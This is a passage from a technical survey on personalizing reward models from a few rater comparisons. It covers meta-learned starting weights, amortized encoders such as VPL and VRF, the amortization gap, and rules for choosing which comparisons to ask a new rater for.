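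The learned spread also limits the harm from fitting noise. When earlier raters hardly differ, S is small and a new rater's answers barely move the estimate. A well-fitted prior should therefore prevent, on average, the kind of loss that Eldagla and colleagues saw when they fitted individual adjustments from five comparisons.

### Model-agnostic meta-learning

Gradient descent can also use what earlier raters have in common, without an explicit distribution. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed training a model's initial parameters so that one or a few gradient steps on a new task produce good predictions. Their method, usually known as MAML, works for any model that learns by gradient descent. If each rater is a task and only the weights adapt, one round of training has four steps:

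1. Sample some seen raters and divide each one's comparisons into a support set and a query set.
2. For each rater, take a gradient step on the support set from the shared start w₀. This inner update gives w_u = w₀ + α Σ_i (1 − p_i) d_i, where α is the step size and the probabilities p_i come from w₀.
3. Compute the loss of w_u on the rater's query set.
4. Change w₀ so as to reduce the total query loss of the sampled raters. This is the outer update.

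MAML scores the adapted weights on a separate query set because a few answers are nearly always easy to fit. If it scored them on the support set, a starting point could do well after one step without helping to predict the rater's other answers. Scoring on other comparisons trains the starting point for use with a new rater, where the adapted weights must predict answers the rater hasn't given.

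The outer update has to account for the effect of w₀ on the inner update. By the chain rule, the gradient of one rater's query loss with respect to the start is

(I − αH) ∇L_query(w_u),

where H is the Hessian of the support loss at w₀. Finn and colleagues call this a gradient through a gradient. They also test a cheaper version that leaves out the Hessian. For two weights the extra computation is trivial, but for a whole neural network it requires another backward pass.

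If every rater's loss were quadratic with the same curvature and noise were negligible, the best starting point w₀ would be the average of the seen raters' weights. When curvature differs between raters, a start trained in this way can differ from that average. Raters whose own support answers correct less of the error depend more on w₀, so they have more influence on it.

Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, connect MAML to the hierarchical model. Stopping after a few steps leaves the estimate between the start and the best fit to the support answers, just as a prior does. For linear regression with squared error they show that the match is exact: k gradient steps from w₀ give the most probable weights under a normal prior with mean w₀. With one weight, a loss of curvature h and a small enough step size α, the variance of this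 implied prior is

((1 − αh)^(−k) − 1) / h,

or approximately kα when αh is small. More steps or larger steps therefore correspond to a wider prior. In this setting, MAML is empirical Bayes with a single best estimate for each rater in place of an average over all possible weights.

For logistic regression the match is only approximate, because the curvature changes as the weights move. In the running example, one step of size 0.8 from (0.5, 0.5) gives (1.02, 0.22), very close to the (1.00, 0.19) from the explicit prior. But further steps without a penalty would keep moving the weights away from both estimates, because the three answers are perfectly separable.

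Another weakness of the implied prior is that its variance depends on the step size, the number of steps and the questions the rater happened to get, whereas S describes how much people differ. If the loss is an average over comparisons, its curvature stays about the same as answers accumulate, so a single step moves the weights the same fraction of the way to their best fit after 50 answers as after five. Under an explicit prior, the starting point would have much less influence after 50. Developers who use a fixed number of steps should therefore train with support sets of about the size they expect from new raters.

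### Meta Reward Modeling

Researchers applied meta-learning to reward functions before they applied it to language-model raters. Meta-inverse reinforcement learning learned a starting reward function from earlier tasks, then adjusted it using a few demonstrations of a new task. In robotics, Hejna and Sadigh's *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) applied the same idea to comparisons, training a reward model on earlier tasks and adapting it to a new one using a few human choices.

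Meta Reward Modeling, which Cai and colleagues proposed in *One Adapts to Any*, combines MAML with shared reward components. The inner loop starts from w₀ and changes only the rater's weights. The outer loop updates both w₀ and the components, using the query losses of the adapted weights. This trains the components to predict well with the weights a rater reaches after a short adaptation, whereas joint maximum likelihood trains them to predict well with each rater's best weights.

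Cai and colleagues take one inner step per rater and train on batches of two raters. They put 10% of each seen rater's training comparisons in the support set and 90% in the query set. For a Reddit TL;DR rater with 100 training comparisons, the method adapts on 10 and is scored on the other 90. Each unseen rater in the same experiment supplies 50 comparisons for adaptation, so the method is trained to adapt from fewer comparisons than it later receives.

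Both loops use Adam, an optimizer that rescales each gradient according to its recent size, with a learning rate of 0.001 on PRISM. If Adam starts afresh for each rater, its first step moves every weight by almost exactly the learning rate, however strong the evidence. With two components, that step can reach only four weight vectors, because each weight moves either up or down by 0.001. The components' scores would have to be large for such a small change to affect many predictions. Training can make them large, and Cai and colleagues find that accuracy on unseen raters rises with the number of comparisons they supply, so the adaptation has some effect.

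The outer loop also gives more influence to raters who remain hard to predict after adaptation. It multiplies the query loss L_u of each rater in the batch by

σ((L_u − τ)/γ).

Here τ is a threshold chosen so that a fraction ρ of the raters have losses above it, and γ controls how sharply the multiplier changes around it. Cai and colleagues set both ρ and γ to 0.5. With two raters whose losses are 0.9 and 0.5, and a threshold halfway between them, the multipliers are 0.60 and 0.40, so the reweighting is mild. Stronger versions did worse. In batches of eight, concentrating on the hardest tenth of raters lowered overall accuracy and did not help the hardest raters.

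Cai and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to measure what each contributes. The table shows percentage accuracy on unseen PRISM raters, averaged over 20 random splits into seen and unseen raters.

| Version | All raters | Worst 10% of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9 | 37.9 |
| Separately trained weights, no meta-learning | 63.1 | 36.1 |
| No reweighting | 64.5 | 37.2 |
| One network in place of weighted components | 63.8 | 37.2 |

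Meta-learning makes the largest difference, but it adds only 1.8 points, or about one more correct prediction in 56. Reweighting adds 0.4 points, or one in 250, which is no more than the standard deviation across divisions (0.4 for the full method and 0.6 without reweighting). The 1.1-point gap in the last row is hard to interpret because that version adapts a whole network in the inner loop, which changes both the number of adapted parameters and the form of the reward.

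In the same paper, the population reward, which ignores individual differences, scores 64.2 on unseen PRISM raters. Fitting separate weights for each rater scores about a point lower than this without meta-learning and 0.7 points higher with it. This is what one would expect from a good starting point when each rater provides very little data.

Chance could produce the low accuracies of the worst raters, so they don't show that some people have unusual tastes. If every rater had ten independent test comparisons and the model had the same 65% chance of predicting each one correctly, the worst tenth of raters would have an average accuracy of 37%, and the worst half 53%. The full method's figures are 37.9% and 53.2%. This is only a rough check because PRISM raters have different numbers of test comparisons, but it suggests that many of the worst raters are ordinary people with unlucky test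 sets. Chance can also cause a high query loss during training, in which case reweighting gives more influence to noise.

### Separating adaptation from a better shared model

A method that learns starting weights and then adapts them to a new rater may do better because the adapted weights reflect that rater, or because training produced a better reward for everyone. Cai and colleagues' ablation does not separate these explanations, because none of its versions tests the learned starting weights on new raters without adapting them.

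Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, show why this control is worth running. They trained a shared instruction that tells a fixed language model how to turn a user's history into a personal profile, and tested it on 200 new users in each of two benchmarks. The trained instruction did no better than the handwritten one it started from, or than one trained on mismatched data, in which each user's profile came from someone else's history. On one benchmark, mismatching the histories changed the accuracy that guided training by 3.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to 11.7. Byrne and colleagues conclude that training improved the instruction's general wording and fitted it to the small validation group, but did not produce a way of adapting to individual users.

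The same failure may not occur with reward weights, because their experiment concerns instructions, and a gradient step on reward weights uses the rater's choices much more directly. Developers can still use the same controls by scoring each new rater with w₀ unchanged and with weights adapted to a different rater's comparisons. There is evidence of individual adaptation only if weights adapted to the rater's own comparisons do better than both.

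Later work in 2026 changes different parts of the procedure. *PerSPL* (2026) addresses the shortage of data from seen raters by adding up to 16 of the model's own predicted labels per rater to each training step. For a new rater, it keeps the components fixed and fits only the weights, using real comparisons. Lee and colleagues use a network that needs no gradient steps for a new rater, only a single pass over the answers.

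Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, keep a shared start but adapt much more than a few weights. Their method, P-TTT, changes matrices inside the language model. Each comparison adds a fixed multiple of v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ to such a matrix, where k⁺ and k⁻ are the network's internal activations for the preferred and rejected responses and v is a learned direction associated with high reward. For a single layer, the resulting change in a response's reward is proportional to

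(Σ_i d_i) · k,

where d_i = k_i⁺ − k_i⁻ and k is the activation for the response. This is again a linear reward, with a weight vector equal to the plain sum of the rater's difference vectors. Unlike an ordinary gradient step, it lacks the factor 1 − p_i, so an answer that the start already predicted counts as much as a surprising one. An outer loop trains the rest of the model to make this simple update useful.

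Wang and colleagues also re-ran Meta Reward Modeling on simulated raters, using two small language models. On PersonalLLM, whose raters combine the scores of ten reward models in different proportions, it reached 58.2% and 57.4%, while P-TTT reached 61.3% and 62.5%. They suggest that adapting only a few weights may limit what Meta Reward Modeling can express, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to tell from this comparison. The population reward scored 48.8% and 50.0%, no better than chance. Meta Reward Modeling's starting point would probably have done little better without adaptation, because it ranks responses identically for every rater. Most of the method's advantage over the population reward must therefore come from adapting to each rater's comparisons.

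## Networks that read comparisons and output an estimate

A learned starting point shortens the optimization for a new rater but doesn't remove it. Developers can avoid this optimization by training a network that takes a rater's labelled comparisons as input and outputs an estimate of their reward weights. Statisticians call this amortized inference because the optimization is done once, during training, and the trained network is reused for every later rater. Adapting to a new rater then takes one forward pass, which means running the network once without computing gradients.

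As in MAML, developers split each seen rater's comparisons into two sets. The network reads the first, called the context set, and has to predict the rater's choices in the second, called the target set. For raters from a single population, the best prediction is the average of σ(w · d) over the density h(w | answers) from the hierarchical model. A large enough network trained on enough raters approaches this prediction without developers having to specify the population density g. This only holds if new raters, their questions and the number of their answers resemble the training data.

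### Turning a set of comparisons into an estimate

The network has to accept any number of comparisons, and their order shouldn't matter. A common design, the Deep Set, applies one small network to each comparison, adds or averages the results, and passes them to a second network. With fixed components, the simplest version outputs a multiple of the sum of the difference vectors, which is the result of one gradient step from zero weights, where every p_i is one half. Training the two networks can give a better estimate than this single step.

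A network that computes its estimate only from the average of the encoded comparisons can't take the number of answers into account. Suppose the rater in the running example gives the same three answers ten times. For the penalized fit, this is equivalent to dividing λ by ten, so the estimate moves from (0.69, −0.11) to (2.51, −0.97). The network returns the same estimate for all 30 answers as for the first three. More answers still help when they differ, because their average becomes less noisy, but the average alone doesn't indicate how reliable it is.

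The output can be a single estimate, a probability distribution or a prediction for the next pair. The difference matters when the answers fit two different raters. Suppose half of all raters have weights (2, −1) and the other half (2, 1). After the three answers, the probability that the rater has weights (2, −1) is 0.68. If a response is one unit briefer and three units more formal than its alternative, a rater with weights (2, −1) prefers it with probability 0.27, and a rater with weights (2, 1) with probability 0.99, so the correct prediction is 0.50. Using the average weight vector, about (2, −0.35), as a single estimate gives 0.72, although no rater has those weights.

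### Variational Preference Learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe a rater by a latent code z, a list of numbers without preset meanings. Their method, VPL, works in four steps:

1. A pretrained language model converts each response, together with its prompt, into a vector.
2. A small network combines the two vectors of each comparison, and an attention layer merges the results into a mean and a variance for each coordinate of z. These define a normal distribution q.
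3. The model draws a code z from q.
4. A reward network takes z and the vector of any new response, and outputs a reward r(x, y, z). The Bradley–Terry model then gives the probability of each choice.

The network that produces q is called the encoder. VPL's last step is a neural network, so the effect of one coordinate of z can depend on the others. If that step computed z · φ(x, y) instead, z would be a weight vector. The code z is also much longer than a typical weight vector. Poddar and colleagues used 512 numbers with the language model GPT-2 and 1,024 with Llama 2.

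Ideally, training would maximize P(answers), the probability of a rater's choices averaged over all possible codes. This average has no simple formula, but its logarithm satisfies

log P(answers) = E_q[log P(answers | z)] − KL(q ‖ p) + KL(q ‖ p*),

where p is a prior over codes, such as a standard normal distribution, and p* is the exact distribution of z given the answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are identical.

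The last term is unknown because p* is unknown. Dropping it leaves a quantity that can't exceed log P(answers), called the evidence lower bound. Developers train the encoder and the reward network together to maximize this bound. The first term is higher for codes that predict the rater's choices well, and the second penalizes distributions that stray from the prior. Developers often multiply the penalty by β to adjust its strength.

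Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated raters built from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Each simulated rater chooses responses by one quality. With two types of rater, and using only pairs on which the two types disagree, VPL with GPT-2 predicted 74.8% of choices correctly from eight comparisons, while the population reward predicted 49.8%. With four types, VPL predicted 61.5% and the population reward 53.5%. VPL still beat the population reward when a quarter of the answers it was given were wrong.

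However, the task is easier than estimating a weight vector. With two types of rater, the encoder only has to identify which type made the comparisons. The comparisons also come from a small pool, with 100 pairs for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2, which Poddar and colleagues liken to a fixed survey. An encoder can learn what each answer to a fixed survey implies without learning to interpret answers to arbitrary questions.

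These UltraFeedback experiments use β = 0, which removes the penalty. Training then tends to narrow q, because a narrower q adds less noise to the code and usually makes the choices easier to predict. The spread of q in these runs is therefore not a reliable measure of how much uncertainty remains after the rater's answers.

### Posterior collapse

VPL can suffer from posterior collapse, a failure already known from other models with latent codes. The encoder outputs the same distribution for every rater, usually the prior, and the reward no longer depends on z, so the model predicts only the population reward. Training can get stuck there because changing either network alone doesn't improve the bound. The reward network predicts best without a code that is pure noise, and as long as it doesn't use the code, the encoder can only improve the bound by matching the prior.

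Kim and Kim (2026) showed in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this happens to VPL. They counted active units, which are the coordinates of z whose means vary noticeably between raters. The table gives their results with Llama 3.1 8B at one setting of β. SPL is their method.

| Simulated raters | Method | Active units | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
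| Two types | Population reward | – | 62.6% |
| Two types | VPL | 91% | 62.7% |
| Two types | SPL | 97% | 63.7% |
| Four types | Population reward | – | 57.4% |
| Four types | VPL | 0% | 57.1% |
| Four types | SPL | 96% | 62.2% |

With four types, VPL collapsed at all three tested values of the penalty weight β, on this model and on a smaller one. With two types, it collapsed at the weakest penalty but not at the middle one, so too strong a penalty can't be the only cause. Kim and Kim point to noisy feedback that is hard to compress into a code, and to a reward network that can already explain many choices from the text alone.

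Active units don't guarantee a useful code, either. With two types, 91% of VPL's coordinates varied between raters, yet its accuracy was almost the same as the population reward's. The difference from Poddar and colleagues' 74.8% is probably due to different data as well as different models. When two equally common types disagree on every pair, no population reward can exceed 50%, so if one reaches 62.6%, the types must agree on many pairs or be unequally common.

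Kim and Kim's remedy starts from an imaginary rater who gives the opposite answer to every question. They noticed that when VPL doesn't collapse, reversing the answers flips the sign of the encoder's mean but doesn't change its variance. Direct fitting with a ridge penalty has this symmetry automatically. Reversing every answer changes each d_i to −d_i, so the estimate changes from ŵ to −ŵ and the Hessian at the estimate stays the same.

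Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL) trains the encoder to behave in the same way. The added loss contains the term ½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)), where μ and μ′ are the means for a rater and the imaginary opposite, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The term is zero when the two means point in opposite directions and one when they point the same way, so an encoder that outputs the same nonzero mean for everyone receives the full penalty. A second term keeps the variances similar.

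SPL also passes the code through a series of transformations, so its distribution doesn't have to be normal, and lets the reward network adjust how much influence the code has. The added training overhead was below 2%. Since Kim and Kim changed three parts of VPL together, the table doesn't show how much each contributes to the gain.

The symmetry suits a population centred on zero weights. If nearly everyone likes accurate answers, a rater who makes the opposite choices is far less plausible than the original, and a good estimate for the reversed choices should stay closer to the population mean. Reversal is still a useful check on any encoder. Some encoders read the text of both responses, so they could infer a rater's tastes from the topic of the questions rather than from the choices. If reversing the choices barely changes the output, the estimate depends little on what the rater prefers.

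### Variational Reward Factorization

Lee and colleagues attribute VPL's weakness to reading each rater in isolation, and bring back the shared reward components. Their method, Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), outputs a weight vector, but gets there through a distribution over positions in a shared space. Their encoder first converts each comparison into a mean μ_i and a variance σ_i² for every coordinate of this space. It then combines them by multiplying the normal densities, which gives

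μ_u = Σ_i (μ_i / σ_i²) / Σ_i (1/σ_i²) and σ_u² = 1 / Σ_i (1/σ_i²).

Comparisons with a smaller variance get more weight. Two comparisons with means 2 and 0 and variances 1 and 4 give a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 0.8. Each answer reduces σ_u², so the result, unlike a plain average, depends on the number of answers. But contradictory answers don't increase σ_u². Two comparisons with variance 1 each give a combined variance of 0.5 whether their means are 2 and 2 or 2 and −2. Lee and colleagues motivate their method with a person whose choices spread over several styles, which should make the estimate less certain. However, the encoder processes each comparison separately, so σ_u² can reflect which comparisons a rater made but not whether they conflict.

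Each reward component k has its own normal distribution in the same space, with mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k. The squared Wasserstein distance between the rater's distribution and the component's is

W_k² = (|μ_u − μ_k|² + |σ_u − σ_k|²) / D,

where D is the number of coordinates. The weight on component k is proportional to exp(−W_k²/τ), and the weights sum to one, as in LoRe. The parameter τ controls how strongly the nearest component dominates.

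The result is a distribution over the rater's position but only a single weight vector. Greater uncertainty about the position shifts weight towards components with similarly wide distributions, which need not be the same as shifting it towards the population average. For example, suppose there is one coordinate, τ = 1, the rater is at 0.5, and the brevity and formality components are at 1 and −1. If both components have a standard deviation of 0.5, the weight on brevity is 0.88 whatever the uncertainty σ_u in the rater's position, because σ_u adds the same amount to both distances. If the formality component has a standard deviation of 1.5 instead, the weight on brevity is 0.95 when σ_u = 0.5 and 0.73 when σ_u = 1.5.

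The last part of VRF reduces the influence of uncertain rewards during training. Let Δ_k be the difference in component k between the preferred and the rejected response. The reward difference is the weighted mean m = Σ_k w_k Δ_k, and its variance is s² = Σ_k w_k (Δ_k − m)². The predicted probability of the choice becomes

σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8)).

With differences of 3 and −1 and equal weights, m is 1 and s² is 4, so the probability drops from 0.73 to 0.65. If all the weight is on one component, s² is zero and the usual formula applies. The variance s² depends on how evenly the weights are spread, not directly on σ_u. A rater who has consistently shown that two components matter equally therefore gets the same reduction as one whose weights are still very uncertain.

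The reduction changes how confidently the model predicts a response but never which response it predicts, so it can raise accuracy only by changing what the components and the encoder learn. Training also penalizes components that lie too close together, and uses a KL penalty to draw raters towards a mixture of the components' distributions rather than a standard normal distribution. Lee and colleagues removed or replaced these parts in turn. The table shows accuracy on unseen raters from the most diverse version of PersonalLLM.

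| Version of VRF | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 95.1% |
| Plain average in place of the product of normals | 95.0% |
| No KL penalty | 93.5% |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 92.5% |
| Standard normal prior in place of the mixture | 91.4% |
| No penalty on close components | 91.4% |

Weighting comparisons by their estimated reliability made almost no difference here, although it is the most direct way to use uncertainty in the encoder. The choice of prior mattered more. Pulling all raters towards one standard normal prior worked worse than using no KL penalty, which fits the posterior collapse explanation.

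### Models without a weight vector

Other methods predict a rater's rewards without producing reward weights. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) uses neural processes, networks that learn from many related tasks to predict new values of a function from a few observed ones. Here, each rater's reward function is one task. An encoder processes each comparison, averages the results and turns the average into a code, which a second network uses to score any new response. In the version the paper describes, the code is a single vector rather than a distribution, so training needs no prior and no KL penalty. The number of context comparisons varies between zero and ten during training, which teaches the network to make a population prediction when it has no comparisons from a rater.

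They also apply the idea directly to the language model that writes the responses. A network reads the rater's comparisons and outputs multipliers for the language model's parameters, which change the style of its output without a separate reward model. This needs more memory, so they train the network with at most six context comparisons.

In 2023, Zhao, Dang and Grover introduced Group Preference Optimization, which predicts a group's preferences from a few examples of its answers. Poddar and colleagues note that it handles discrete answers to a question, while VPL learns rewards for long responses. In 2025, Singh and colleagues proposed Few-Shot Preference Optimization, which places a rater's labelled comparisons in a language model's context. They train the model on many synthetic raters so that it learns to adapt to whichever rater's choices it is given, unlike a general language model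 that is only prompted with someone's choices.

These models don't use a weighted sum, so they can represent tastes that no fixed list of components covers. For example, they can represent a rater who wants brief answers to factual questions and long ones to personal questions, even if no component combines length with topic. But developers lose the convex fit and the Hessian, and they can't use the existing methods for steering a language model towards a weighted sum of rewards. They also can't easily tell whether a poor prediction comes from an inaccurate code for the rater or from a reward network that handles the code badly.

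### The amortization gap

A network trained on many raters may not find the best estimate for any particular rater. The amortization gap is the accuracy lost compared with the best estimate from the same answers. For VPL, the gap can be defined precisely as how much the evidence lower bound would rise from optimizing q separately for each rater while keeping the reward network fixed.

An experiment by Kobalczyk and colleagues is simple enough to estimate by hand the gap in accuracy between a population reward and one fitted to the rater. The options are numbers between 0 and 1. All raters prefer larger numbers up to 0.5. Above 0.5, the reward keeps rising for half of the raters and falls for the other half. If the options are spread evenly, the two types disagree on half of all pairs. A population reward can then predict at most 75% of choices, which matches the baseline they report. The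 simulated raters never make mistakes, so one answer to a pair on which the types disagree identifies the rater's type. The chance that n random pairs include no such pair is 0.5ⁿ, so the best possible accuracy is 1 − 0.25 × 0.5ⁿ.

| Answers | Neural process | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | nearly 100% |

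After three answers, the network is almost nine percentage points short. The network that scores the options could cause some of this, but the total shortfall with ten answers is under three points, so most of the shortfall at three probably comes from interpreting the answers badly. Averaging may contribute, because it dilutes an answer that identifies the rater's type with others that reveal nothing.

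In this experiment the gap narrows as the number of answers grows. Shenfeld and colleagues got the opposite result when they tested PReF, which fits a new rater's weights directly, against VPL on a dataset in which a language model simulates 84 raters. Each rater has two traits, such as a preference for concise responses.

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
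| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |

The 95% intervals extend 1.6 to 1.8 points either way, so the methods' scores are tied at five answers but clearly different at twenty. Shenfeld and colleagues describe the measure in their text as AUC, which indicates how well a reward separates preferred from rejected responses, but their table caption describes the same numbers as win rates over responses from the initial model. The ranking is the same either way, but the size of the difference is hard to interpret.

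An amortization gap would produce this pattern. A direct fit becomes more accurate as answers accumulate, but errors in how the network turns answers into an estimate can persist. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that networks that learn from examples in their input don't use large numbers of examples well. But PReF and VPL also have different reward models, and PReF normally chooses its own questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the method of inference. The number of comparisons per rater in training could also matter. Poddar and colleagues trained VPL on at most eight in their language-model experiments, which gives an encoder no training on sets of twenty.

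Direct fitting isn't always more accurate than a trained encoder. In the most diverse version of PersonalLLM that Lee and colleagues used, PReF reached 81.1% on unseen raters and VPL reached 86.9%, though the population reward did better than both, at 90.5%. PReF scored 94.4% on seen raters, which suggests that its components were adequate and that it lost accuracy when fitting weights to a few answers. A trained encoder has an advantage at that step because it has learned from earlier raters which weights are plausible, whereas PReF's penalty pulls the weights towards zero.

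The speed of amortization matters mainly when there are many raters. Lee and colleagues measured 0.6 milliseconds per rater for VRF and 0.2 for VPL, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for PAL, LoRe and PReF. These times exclude the language model's pass over the comparisons. Saving a tenth of a second hardly matters to one person answering questions, but for a million raters the faster methods would take ten minutes or less and the slower ones 23 to 32 hours.

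Developers can also combine the two approaches by starting from the network's output and taking a few optimization steps to fit the rater's answers. Suppose a network reads the three answers in the running example and outputs (1.4, 0.6). With the earlier population mean of (0.5, 0.5) and variances of 1, the best penalized estimate is (1.00, 0.19). One step of Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse Hessian, moves the weights from (1.4, 0.6) to (0.97, 0.16).

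The penalty in this refinement should still pull the estimate towards the population mean, because pulling it towards the network's output would count the same answers twice, once through the network and once through the fit. With a convex loss and enough steps, the result no longer depends on the network. Stopping early can be better if the network has learned something that a normal prior can't express, such as two separate clusters of raters. Developers can use seen raters to choose the number of steps, just as they do to choose λ.

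Refining a VPL code is riskier. The reward network makes the problem non-convex, and eight answers can't determine 512 numbers. The prior would have to supply most of the information, but training with β = 0 doesn't penalize the encoder for producing codes far from the prior.

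## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

The methods so far take a rater's comparisons as given. Developers who collect the comparisons themselves can also choose which pairs of responses to show the rater. This is called active query selection, and it aims to reach the same accuracy with fewer comparisons.

Random pairs waste answers because many of the answers are predictable and so add little to the Fisher information. Random pairs also tend to test the same difference repeatedly. If the long responses in a pool are mostly formal and the short ones mostly casual, nearly every random pair whose responses differ much compares a long, formal response with a short, casual one. Fifty such pairs may not show whether the rater cares about length or formality.

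### Conjoint analysis and volume removal

Market researchers studied this problem before language models existed. In choice-based conjoint analysis, respondents choose among product profiles, and researchers infer how much each feature matters to them. Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2003), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, adapt each respondent's questions to that person's earlier answers. Each answer becomes an inequality on the weights, like those that define the wedge in the running example, and the weights that satisfy all the inequalities form a polyhedron. The next question is meant to cut across the polyhedron's longest axes and split it into parts of similar size. In one application, 354 people chose from sets of four executive education programmes that varied on eight features.

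A wrong answer permanently cuts the true weights out of the polyhedron. A rater with weights (2, −1) gives all three answers of the running example with probability 0.47, so more than half the time at least one answer would exclude the true weights. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* addresses this by accounting for response errors and using an informative prior when choosing questions.

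Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, developed a related rule for people who compare two trajectories of a simulated car. They keep a probability density over the weights and, after each answer, multiply it by the probability of that answer. Without rescaling, the density then integrates to less than one, and the shortfall is the volume that the answer removed. Let

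P̄ = E[σ(w · d)]

be the probability that the rater chooses the first response, averaged over the current density. Choosing the first response removes a volume of 1 − P̄, and choosing the second removes P̄. In the version that *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) gives, the best pair is the one for which the smaller of these volumes is largest. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use the expected volume instead, which for two options is 2P̄(1 − P̄). Both versions are highest when P̄ is one half.

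But P̄ can be one half for two reasons. Half the plausible weight vectors may favour each response, so the answer would separate the two halves. Or the rater may be unable to tell the responses apart, so every weight vector gives even odds and the answer provides no information. Two identical responses have d = 0, so they always get the highest possible score. Bıyık and colleagues prove this and conclude that volume removal works in practice only because optimizers settle on other local solutions. In their example, a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate asks whether the user would prefer 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

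### Expected information gain

Houlsby and colleagues avoid this problem in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) by choosing the question that is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights the most. They measure uncertainty by entropy, written H(·) in the next formula. For a yes-or-no answer with probability p, the entropy in bits is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

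which is 1 at even odds and 0 when the answer is certain. The expected information gain can be written in two equivalent forms:

H(w) − E[H(w | answer)] = h(P̄) − E[h(σ(w · d))].

The left side is the expected fall in the entropy of the weights. The right side is easier to compute because it only involves the entropy of a single answer. It is the uncertainty about the rater's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known. Developers estimate it by averaging over weight vectors sampled from the current density.

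To compare the two rules, suppose again that half of all raters have weights (2, −1) and half (2, 1), and that a new rater hasn't answered anything yet.

| Difference vector | Probability for (2, −1) | Probability for (2, 1) | Expected volume removed | Information gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
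| (0, 3) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| (1, 2) | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Volume removal gives a pair of identical responses the same score as a pair that differs by three units of formality, although the rater's choice in the formality pair is nearly enough to identify their type. It also ranks the identical pair above the last pair, which is moderately informative.

Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules with 15 participants on two simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each question. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

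Developers can use the same framework to decide when to stop asking questions. They can set the minimum expected information gain that justifies asking each question, and should stop once no remaining question exceeds its minimum. Looking one question ahead is enough because the expected gain from several questions is never more than the sum of their separate expected gains. For the same reason, choosing questions one at a time from a finite set yields at least 63% of the information in the best set of the same size.

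Bıyık and colleagues also let raters answer "About Equal". In their model, with a threshold of 1, a rater gives this answer 46% of the time when the two rewards are equal and about 10% of the time when they differ by 3. A single "About Equal" is therefore evidence that w · d is close to zero. If raters have to pick one of the two responses, the same comparison must be repeated to show this.

### Optimal design

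An older approach from statistics, which needs no sampling, is to choose comparisons that make the inverse of the Fisher information small by some measure, and with it the estimation error. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) reviews the main criteria for Bradley–Terry comparisons. A-optimal designs minimize the sum of the weights' variances, and G-optimal designs minimize the variance of predictions for new responses. D-optimal designs maximize the determinant of the information matrix, which minimizes the volume of the confidence ellipsoid.

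For one more question, the D-optimal choice has a simple form. Adding a comparison with difference vector d changes the Hessian from H to H + p(1 − p) d dᵀ, if the estimate stays where it is, and a standard identity gives

det(H + p(1 − p) d dᵀ) = det(H) × (1 + p(1 − p) dᵀH⁻¹d).

The best next pair therefore maximizes p(1 − p) dᵀH⁻¹d, where dᵀH⁻¹d is the remaining variance of the predicted reward difference and p(1 − p) measures how uncertain the rater's answer is. If the density over weights is roughly normal, its entropy falls by about ½ log₂(1 + p(1 − p) dᵀH⁻¹d) bits, so D-optimal design and maximizing information gain lead to largely the same choice of pairs.

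Developers can also use the formula to choose how large the difference between the two responses should be. As a difference vector gets longer without changing direction, dᵀH⁻¹d grows with the square of its length while p(1 − p) shrinks. Their product peaks at a predicted reward difference of about 2.4, even though the rater then has a 92% predicted chance of choosing the better response.

Shen and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing comparisons, using two datasets and three language models. Two rules from classical experimental design theory, applied to the last layer of the reward model, gave the best and most stable results. The study trained one reward for all raters, but the last layer of a reward model is a weighted sum, so the same formulas apply to a new rater's weights.

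### PReF's procedure

Shenfeld and colleagues choose questions for a new rater in PReF by a similar rule, which they take from work on logistic bandits, a class of problems in which a learner chooses options and sees only yes-or-no outcomes. After a random first question, each round has four steps:

1. Fit the weights ŵ to the answers so far with the ridge penalty, and compute the Hessian H at ŵ.
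2. Form a confidence set, the ellipsoid of all w with (w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ) ≤ ζ².
3. Score a candidate pair by the largest error that its predicted reward difference could have if the true weights lie in the ellipsoid.
4. Show the rater the pair with the highest score and record the answer.

The largest error in step 3 has an exact formula. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

max |w · d − ŵ · d| = ζ √(dᵀH⁻¹d),

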